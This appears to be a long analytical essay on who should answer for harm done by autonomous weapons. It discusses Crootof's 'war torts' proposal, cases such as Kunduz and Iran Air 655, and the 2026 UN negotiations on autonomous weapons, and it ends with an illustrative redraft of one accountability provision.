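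Victims might not be able to afford a case against a foreign state, and their own government might have political reasons not to bring one. Crootof therefore suggests "International Representative Plaintiffs", officials who would sue on victims' behalf much as prosecutors bring criminal charges. She would prefer a new tribunal, because in 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members, including only one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

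But the need to prove a violation may bring fault back in. The laws of war excuse a soldier's honest and reasonable mistakes. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the drone still mistook the bus for a troop carrier, the state could argue that there was no violation. Crootof replies that we should attribute the drone's acts to the state whether we compare the drone to a missile or to a soldier. But attributing an act to the state doesn't establish that the act was unlawful. Liability would be strict only if a tribunal could find a violation from the result alone, or if states agreed to pay for lawful harm too.

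### What the payments would change

Crootof expects strict liability to make armies use autonomous weapons more carefully and use fewer of them. Suppose each drone flight has a 1% chance of wrongly killing one person, and the state must pay $2 million for each death. Expected compensation is then $20,000 a flight. If $3,000 of extra checks would halve the risk, the army should make them, because they would reduce expected compensation by $10,000. It should also cancel any flight worth less to it than $13,000, the cost of the checks plus the remaining expected compensation. If the state had to pay only for carelessness, it would owe nothing for deaths that occurred despite the checks, so the army would have no financial reason to cancel a flight worth $5,000.

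The effect of such payments depends heavily on their size and on whose budget they come from. After a strike in Afghanistan in 2015, the United States paid $6,000 for each death. At that price the expected bill is $60 a flight, and the checks would cost far more than they saved. If the treasury pays and the air force's budget stays the same, the officers who plan the flights may hardly notice.

One might also object to putting a price on such deaths. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee, who wrote that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". She would keep criminal law for people who use the weapons recklessly or to commit war crimes. But a rich state whose officers all took reasonable care could still decide to pay for the deaths of forty villagers a year and keep using the weapons.

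Applying strict liability only to autonomous weapons could also lead armies to choose worse weapons. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill someone on 2% of flights and autonomous weapons on 1%, but the state would have to pay for the crews' mistakes only if they were careless. The army would then save money by sending the crews, although they would kill twice as many people. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses self-driving cars and medical software rather than weapons, but it proposes "tech neutrality" in liability law partly to avoid such perverse incentives. It also distinguishes the responsibility gap, which concerns blame, from the liability gap, the risk that victims will bear their own losses. Crootof's proposal addresses only the liability gap.

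### From autonomous weapons to all civilian harm

In 2016 Crootof treated autonomous weapons as a test case and left open whether states should pay for other harm to civilians. In her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she argues that they should, even when the harm comes from lawful acts. If an army bombs an ammunition dump and the blast kills a family next door, the attack may be lawful because the expected harm was not excessive. Under her proposal, the state would still owe compensation.

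This removes both the difficulty of proving a violation and the incentive to send human crews. It also makes the weapon's autonomy largely irrelevant to whether victims are compensated, which seems right, since a man who loses his leg is harmed just as much whether or not the weapon was autonomous. Hathaway and Squires (2026) observe in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states currently owe nothing for lawful harm, and that victims of unlawful attacks often receive nothing either.

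Crootof's shorter essay about Ukraine, *The Case for War Torts* (2022), argues for a permanent institution instead of a new commission for each war that attracts enough sympathy. She hopes a central record of civilian harm would help armies learn from their mistakes. Her *Implementing War Torts* (2023) compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts, and considers who should be able to claim and against whom.

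One option in the essay on Ukraine is to let claimants choose between a fairly quick and certain payment from a commission and suing the state before a tribunal, partly to find out what happened. The choice is valuable because strict liability is easier for victims when nobody has to investigate the state's precautions, but without that investigation a family may never learn why the army dropped the bomb that killed their son.

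The main objection to the wider scheme is that it might change how wars are fought in unpredictable ways. In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen thinks that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests in the laws of war. For example, an enemy who knew the other side had to pay for every dead civilian would have another reason to put guns next to a school. In *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, Smart nevertheless supports paying all civilian victims. She thinks the case is particularly strong when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict.

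### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. No autonomous weapon was involved. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given the American military the hospital's coordinates. According to American investigators, the crew had taken off without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and the coordinates they received for a Taliban-held building directed their sensors to an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description, chose the hospital, and aimed and fired the guns themselves.

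The aftermath had several parts.

- Sanctions: the military disciplined 16 people, including a general. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and destruction.
- Criminal charges: there were none, although the investigators found that some people had unintentionally broken the laws of war.
- Payments: the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It described the payments to victims as condolences, not as compensation it owed.
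- Explanation: the military published a long report with many passages blacked out. MSF wanted an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which needs the consent of the states concerned. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan consented.

Compensation, sanction, blame and a public account were therefore separated from one another at Kunduz, although people had controlled every shot. Some of those 16 people were probably to blame for carelessness, but the families had no independent means of finding out which. Because this separation can happen without autonomous weapons, it doesn't prove that machines make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, though many people would have cited the case as proof if an autonomous gunship had destroyed the hospital and the same things had followed.

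Autonomy could still have changed what happened after the hospital strike. If the army had sent an autonomous gunship to look for a building of the same description, officers could still have been at fault for launching it without the list of protected sites, and the army could still have disciplined them. But there would have been no crew to punish, or to explain why the hospital looked like the right building. So autonomy could have made the explanation worse. The low payments and the refusal of an outside inquiry, however, were political choices that a government could make after any strike.

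### What a payment settles

A week after the attack in Kunduz, the Pentagon announced that it would pay the victims. The military presented its investigators' findings about six weeks later, so the decision to pay could not have rested on a finding about who was at fault. Paying the families would also have been a poor reason to cancel the investigation.

The United States likewise offered money soon after it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Crootof writes that the American ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, although according to other accounts, the system identified it correctly. In either case, the crew authorised the attack. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice for $61.8 million, more than $200,000 for each person killed, without admitting fault. The Navy never publicly punished anyone. Because of the settlement,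 the court never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

Crootof uses the case to argue that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. She thinks the "War Guilt Clause" of the Treaty of Versailles would likewise have humiliated Germans less if it had clearly meant that Germany owed money, not that it was guilty. War torts might appeal to governments for this reason. But if governments agree to pay because paying implies no blame, nobody can later cite the payment as evidence that they have dealt with the blame.

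A defender of tort law could object that a court judgment is different from a gift. Crootof mentions John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky's view that tort liability is a practical form of moral responsibility for wrongfully injuring someone. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) also argues that civilians should be able to use tort law to vindicate their rights as well as recover their losses. This seems a good reason to prefer a judgment to a condolence payment. If a tribunal had held that the United States owed the families in Kunduz compensation for an unlawful attack, it would have recognised that they had been wronged. The ruling still would not have settled whether the gunner, the general or neither was to blame. A judgment under Crootof's wider scheme would establish less, since the state would also pay for lawful attacks.

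### Whether compensation matters more than blame

One could accept all this and still think that war torts would do more good than blame. Suppose a drone kills twelve people. In one case, an officer goes to prison, but the families receive nothing and the army keeps flying the same drones. In the other, nobody goes to prison, but the state pays for the funerals and the children's schooling, and the army grounds the drones because they have become too expensive. Most people living under those drones would surely choose the second.

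Criminal trials are also a poor way of compensating people. The International Criminal Court ordered Ahmad al-Mahdi to pay reparations for attacking historic shrines in Timbuktu, but he could not afford them, so a fund financed mostly by voluntary contributions had to cover the cost. By late 2022, 740 people had received payments.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would rather adapt criminal law than rely on strict liability. They want courts to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators" so that command responsibility and accessory liability can apply to crimes involving systems such as Lavender. This might reach a commander who ignored clear warnings about a system. But calling the software a subordinate does not show that the commander knew or should have known what it would do. If a court also dropped that requirement,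 it would in effect be applying strict liability to a person instead of a state, which is much harder to justify.

Crootof fears that criminal law will expand if victims have no other remedy, because after a bad enough accident the public will demand that someone be punished. She also opposes making negligence a war crime, arguing that accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. That claim is probably too strong, because American military law, as she notes, already criminalises some negligent killings without making every American commander a criminal.

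States don't have to choose between compensation and blame. Crootof wants war torts to exist alongside war crimes. A government might pay and then treat the matter as closed, so it would be sensible to forbid settlements that require families to give up their right to an investigation.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Crootof would make the state pay without anyone having to find a culpable person. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard suggested in 2022 that individuals should instead volunteer to be responsible. They call this the "moral gambit", and Chomanski (2023) describes and criticises it in *A Moral Bind?*. Before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, the people who design, develop and deploy it would knowingly accept moral responsibility for whatever it does, including things nobody could predict, while hoping that nothing goes wrong.

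Taddeo and Blanchard set conditions for the gambit. People must be free to refuse, must understand the system, and must have weighed its risks and benefits. The armed forces must audit the system and provide redress for mistakes. They would also allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, such as a drone meant to disable vehicles, because with lethal ones it would be a gamble with other people's lives. This distinction is odd, because disabling a lorry at high speed may also kill the driver. They recognise this risk and want it reduced as far as possible, but the officer would still be gambling with the driver's life.

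Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce the bargain. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack on American troops, then admitted it was a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defense secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether a case went to trial. He sees little reason to expect a military that punished nobody for ten deaths to punish an officer whose non-lethal drone wrecks the wrong lorries.

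If armies did enforce the bargain, Chomanski thinks officers might become too cautious. An officer who uses a drone and hits the wrong target will be blamed, but one who doesn't use it probably won't be, even if using it would have saved lives. He compares the cautious officer to an official at the American drug regulator in the early 1980s. A review team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, although reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The official agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to approve it because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

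Chomanski's first worry is better supported than his second. The comparison with insulin works best for a system that intercepts rockets, where people can die if it isn't used, and less well when the alternative to using the drone is not to attack. Kunduz also weakens the first worry somewhat, since the military did discipline 16 people. Making the state pay could ease both problems, because an outside tribunal would not depend on the army's willingness to punish its own, and officers would not have to fear ruin for a reasonable decision. But officers might then have too little reason to be careful, unless the army passed on some of the cost to the units that caused it.

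### Whether volunteering can make someone blameworthy

Suppose the officer accepts the gambit, takes every precaution, and the drone then burns down a clinic because of a flaw no one could have found. By volunteering, she has made herself answerable, so she can't refuse to explain her decision to the clinic's owners. If she also promised to pay for the damage, she owes them money. People can take on such duties by agreeing to them, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan.

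Blame doesn't seem to work the same way. If the organiser of a garden party says "blame me if it rains", and it rains, the guests may ask him to pay for a tent, but he is no more to blame for the rain than before he spoke. Similarly, the officer's consent can't change what she knew about the flaw or whether she could have prevented the fire.

The officer's consent answers one of Sparrow's objections, that it would be unfair to make her take the blame for something she did not control. She could have declined, provided that the army does not quietly refuse to promote officers who decline. But consent can make a treatment fair without making it deserved. A boxer has no complaint when his opponent hits him, because he agreed to fight, but he has done nothing wrong to deserve the blow.

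Volunteering may still be evidence of fault. If she accepted responsibility for a drone that she knew no one had tested near buildings, she was reckless, and she would have been just as reckless without accepting it. She would also be to blame if she refused, after the fire, to give the explanation she had promised, but only for breaking the promise, not for burning the clinic.

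## The United Nations text of 2026 on autonomous weapons

An officer may promise to explain what her drone did, but her army can stop her from speaking unless a rule requires an explanation. Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

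In 2017 the work passed to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and diplomats do most of the talking. Its last mandate, repeated in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

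The group adopted the elements in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The official date is 4 September, presumably because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock.

### Three texts compared

The group had agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States helped draft them and has cited them ever since. The second text in the table is the December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The third is the set of elements in the group's final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

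| | Guiding principles, 2019 | Draft, December 2025 | Elements adopted in September 2026, as participants describe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Interaction between humans and machines should ensure lawful use | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Humans keep responsibility, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" | Humans and states remain "responsible and accountable", since neither can be transferred to machines | Measures on both; the sentence about machines probably survives |
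| Chain of command | A responsible human chain of command helps to ensure accountability | It helps to ensure both control and accountability | Present in the draft of 3 September, and not among the reported deletions |
| Understanding the weapon | Risk assessment | Testing and training, so that people understand its limits and likely effects | People must be able to understand its use and likely effects |
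| Legal force | None | None | None |

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the definition was adopted that it depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. A Patriot battery can fire without authorisation in automatic mode, so it would seem to be covered even when its crew has chosen the other mode. The munition that searched farmland for launchers is also covered, because it itself selects which launcher to attack. Lavender is not covered, because it only recommends targets.

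The December draft treats human judgement and control as a means, "needed to ensure" that the use of the weapons complies with international law. This gives little support to the view that a moral agent should decide who dies, even if a machine would break no laws. The draft did require "due regard for ethical considerations", but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version cuts the reference to ethics.

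The word order also changed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". "Control" by itself might include a software limit that no person can change in time. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the text does make that clear, the change matters little.

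The phrase "responsible chain of command" is easier to misread, because "responsible" here refers to role responsibility, not blame for a particular death. The chair pointed out in another United Nations transcript that the people who control a system may not be the same as those in the broader chain of command. A colonel may therefore be accountable for a drone that only a sergeant can call back. This is reasonable if the colonel chose and trained the sergeant, but much less so if she had no say in the sergeant's selection or training.

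### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

According to the December draft, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this sentence, and hardly anyone seems to object to it. But people who endorse it might mean any of three things.

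1. Machines cannot bear blame.
2. Humans keep their legal duties when they use a machine.
3. If a machine wrongfully kills someone, some human will in fact face a sanction.

The first claim is about what machines are like, and most philosophers in this debate accept it for present machines. The second is about law, and it is also right. An officer has to take feasible precautions before an attack whether she uses a rifle or an autonomous drone. The third is a prediction about what courts and armies will do.

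The first claim does not imply the third. Sparrow accepts that machines can't bear blame, and uses this as a premise in arguing that nobody is responsible. He may be wrong, but he isn't contradicting himself. An avalanche can't bear blame either, but that doesn't mean a person is to blame when one buries a village.

The second claim also does not imply the third. Suppose a swimming pool installs a camera to detect drowning swimmers. The lifeguard still has a duty to watch the water. If a swimmer drowns although the lifeguard did everything he should, nobody ought to punish the lifeguard. If he was asleep, somebody ought to punish him, but the owner may keep the matter quiet. The lifeguard had the same duty in both cases, and it did not guarantee a sanction in either.

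The same is true of the careless commander who replaced her platoon with drones. She still has a duty to take precautions, but the International Criminal Court may be unable to convict her for carelessness alone. Even together, the first two claims don't guarantee a sanction, which also requires that someone broke a duty, that the law penalizes the breach, and that an institution has the power and the will to impose the penalty.

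The word "since" is odd too. To infer that humans are responsible from the fact that machines can't be blamed, we need the premise that someone is always responsible for a death. That premise is false, because nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths. The draft doesn't need it anyway, because it only makes people responsible for "their decisions", and they are responsible for those because they made them. A general remains responsible for his orders even though his soldiers can be blamed as well.

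The 2019 principle stated that humans must keep responsibility because accountability can't be transferred, which draws a conclusion about responsibility from a premise about accountability. The December draft is more consistent because it uses both words in both halves of the sentence, but a government could still be unsure whether it had promised a trial, an explanation or both.

The sentence probably survived in some form. Peru and Mozambique supported the principle in early September, according to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the United States had suggested a change to the paragraph. When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he mentioned no change to that paragraph. He later told delegates preparing for the Review Conference that the adopted elements included measures on responsibility and accountability,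 according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch does not list the sentence among the deletions. None of these accounts quotes the final wording, which would need to be checked in the report itself.

Another provision of the December draft is closer to the third claim. States "must ensure individual accountability" for warfare involving these weapons, but only in accordance with their existing obligations. If those obligations already let a careless commander go free, the provision adds nothing. The draft also required effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. These would help with accountability, and with answerability inside the army, but would not give the family of someone killed a right to ask questions. On 3 September the chair cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials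 to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a United Nations transcript.

The draft recommended understandable interfaces, clear instructions and training as ways to promote "human responsibility and accountability". These measures mainly improve control. They can also make blame fairer, because a well-trained operator has fewer excuses. But they do not provide for a court, so an army could follow all three without ever hearing a case.

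### The four deleted requirements

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier drafts had not always included all four. Acheson (2026) noted in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants regretted the absence of three of them from the December draft. All four were in the draft that delegates discussed on 1 September.

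Each would have served different notions.

- Predictability, or knowing in advance roughly what the weapon will do, serves control. It also bears on blame, because people who could have foreseen a harm have a weaker excuse.
- Reliability, or doing the intended thing nearly every time, serves control as well. A munition that always takes lorries carrying pipes for launchers is predictable but not reliable.
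- Explainability, or being able to find out why the system produced a given output, mainly serves answerability. If the explanation arrives before the attack, it can also serve control.
- Traceability serves accountability and answerability, though states disagreed about what it means.

Engineers call a system traceable if they can reconstruct its history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom objected that this technical meaning differs from the one readers might assume, which is that investigators can trace a weapon's actions back to a person. The British delegate thought the technical meaning so close to explainability that the text should mention only explainability. Neither meaning is quite the "tracing" of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which requires a person who understands the system and her own part in using it. A complete log might make a system traceable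 in the engineers' sense even if no such person existed.

This may weaken control only modestly. The chair reports that the adopted measures still require that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, which serves much of the purpose of requiring predictability. But in the revision of 3 September he had changed the requirement from ensuring that people do understand the weapon to ensuring that they can, because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. If only the engineers knew that the munition confuses pipes with missile tubes, an army might claim to have met the new requirement, although the old one would have required it to tell the commander.

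The loss to answerability seems greater, since a requirement about anticipated effects does not help investigators reconstruct what actually happened. Even so, explainability and traceability would only have produced better records, without giving the ambulance driver's sister any more right to see them.

Human Rights Watch lists two other deletions that affect who must answer to whom. The final version no longer refers to design and development, although the 2019 principles required accountability for developing weapons as well as for using them. This omission draws attention away from engineers and officials, who often have more time to prevent a mistake than anyone operating the weapon. The scope also narrowed from international law in general to the laws of war. Human-rights law still applies to states that have accepted it, whether or not the text mentions it, but a family relying on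 the right to a remedy can't cite the new text.

### Why some states wanted less

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The states that wanted narrower wording gave reasons, and some are better than their critics acknowledge.

Türkiye put its reasons on record just before the text was adopted. It said that, in its understanding, the references to control and human judgement created no legal standards beyond the existing laws of war and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read paragraphs containing the word "must" as reflecting only duties that each state already had. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of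 the rules on protecting civilians and requires legal reviews of new weapons. It did not want to accept those rules indirectly by agreeing to the text. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

Türkiye is right that control need not be constant, as the case of the munition over empty farmland suggests. The first part of its statement is more damaging, because if "control" adds nothing to existing law, an officer who obeys that law has all the control she needs, and the phrase gives her no further guidance.

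Russia agreed that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States, according to the Lieber Institute, has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control".

Other states had technical worries. The United Kingdom observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking how predictable and reliable a weapon had to be. Australia sensibly suggested that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement on which lawful use depends. A naval gun defending a ship in the open sea could then meet the standard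 more easily than a drone over a town.

The group sometimes deleted a provision because it couldn't find an acceptable verb. The December draft had a paragraph on not manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it belongs in treaties, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He removed the paragraph and left the question for future negotiations.

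### The case for open wording

Any of 128 countries can block the text, so rejecting a vague sentence may realistically mean having no sentence on the subject. Portugal argued that delegates could be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty or developing new law. France similarly described the text as a collection of elements that states could refine later. Vague wording at this stage keeps reluctant states in the talks, including those most likely to build the weapons.

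Open terms can also be useful after states have agreed on them. The laws of war already require "feasible" precautions and forbid "excessive" civilian harm, and nobody has replaced these words with numbers. A rule requiring that operators have at least 20 seconds to abort would be unworkable for intercepting a rocket that lands in 15, and too lax for a strike on a house. The technology also changes, so precise language might be out of date before enough countries ratified it.

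This seems a good defence of leaving open how much control a weapon needs, but a weaker one of leaving open whether a provision is about control, sanctions or explanations. Lawyers can argue about what counts as feasible because they agree that the word concerns precautions. If one government takes "accountability" to require a tribunal and another takes it to require a log file, they have no shared question to argue about. Each can then comply on its own reading, and the second government will spend much less doing so.

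Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the September text, although it did not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch thought the text watered down but still a sufficient foundation for negotiating such a treaty, and wanted states to agree in November to start. A text that both could accept was a diplomatic success, but it postponed the disagreement over a treaty to the next meeting.

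### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had a majority but not consensus. By September, 76 states had endorsed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties (about 55%). Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

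The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. A News reports that the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate therefore leaves open whether the result will be a treaty or only a political text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the campaigner Beatrice Fihn said the decision put the problem off for two more years.

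States could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the Convention, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Red Cross says that in October 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia considers other forums counterproductive. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine treaty or the cluster-munitions treaty, so a stronger text negotiated this way might bind the countries that need it least.

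Whether the instrument is binding is also separate from what it requires. If a binding protocol only declared that accountability can't be transferred to machines, prosecutors would still not know whom to charge. Courts could not enforce a political declaration, even if it clearly set out who should explain a strike.

### One provision redrafted

Three separate duties could replace the sentence about machines and the duty to ensure individual accountability. The following redraft is an illustration, and no state has proposed it.

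1. Control. Before each use of an autonomous weapon, the state must name a commander who understands what the weapon can and can't do. She must have the authority and the means to limit its targets, area and time of operation, and to refuse to launch it.
2. Sanction. The state must make it a criminal or disciplinary offence to deploy such a weapon recklessly or to supervise it negligently. A court or disciplinary body must have jurisdiction over everyone who approved, configured or used the weapon. It may punish only those whom it finds at fault.
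3. Explanation. If an attack may have harmed civilians, the state must name an official to explain to an independent investigator, and to the victims or their families, why it used the weapon and what precautions it took. This duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault. The investigator must approve any decision to withhold information from the families.

If the munition killed the driver of a lorry carrying pipes, investigators applying the first paragraph would ask whether the commander knew about the pipes and could have refused the launch. Under the second, a disciplinary body might find the commander careless, blame whoever left the pipes out of the manual, or find nobody at fault. The driver's brother would receive an explanation in each case. The redraft does not mention moral blame, because governments can't make someone blameworthy by agreeing that she is.

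The third paragraph names an official rather than the commander because a person facing charges may have a right to remain silent. If the commander were the only person who could speak for the army and she stayed silent, the brother would get no answer. The official would need access to her reports and the weapon's records, and might still be unable to explain why the weapon selected that lorry.

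Türkiye would presumably object that all three paragraphs create new duties, and Russia that the first prescribes a method of control. Changing "must" to "should" would partly meet these objections and keep the three duties distinct. A more serious worry is that separate duties are easier to remove. Almost nobody would object to a sentence about responsibility and accountability in general, but a paragraph letting foreign families question an army would be an obvious one to cut. Supporters of the third paragraph might then have to decide whether to accept the first two without it.
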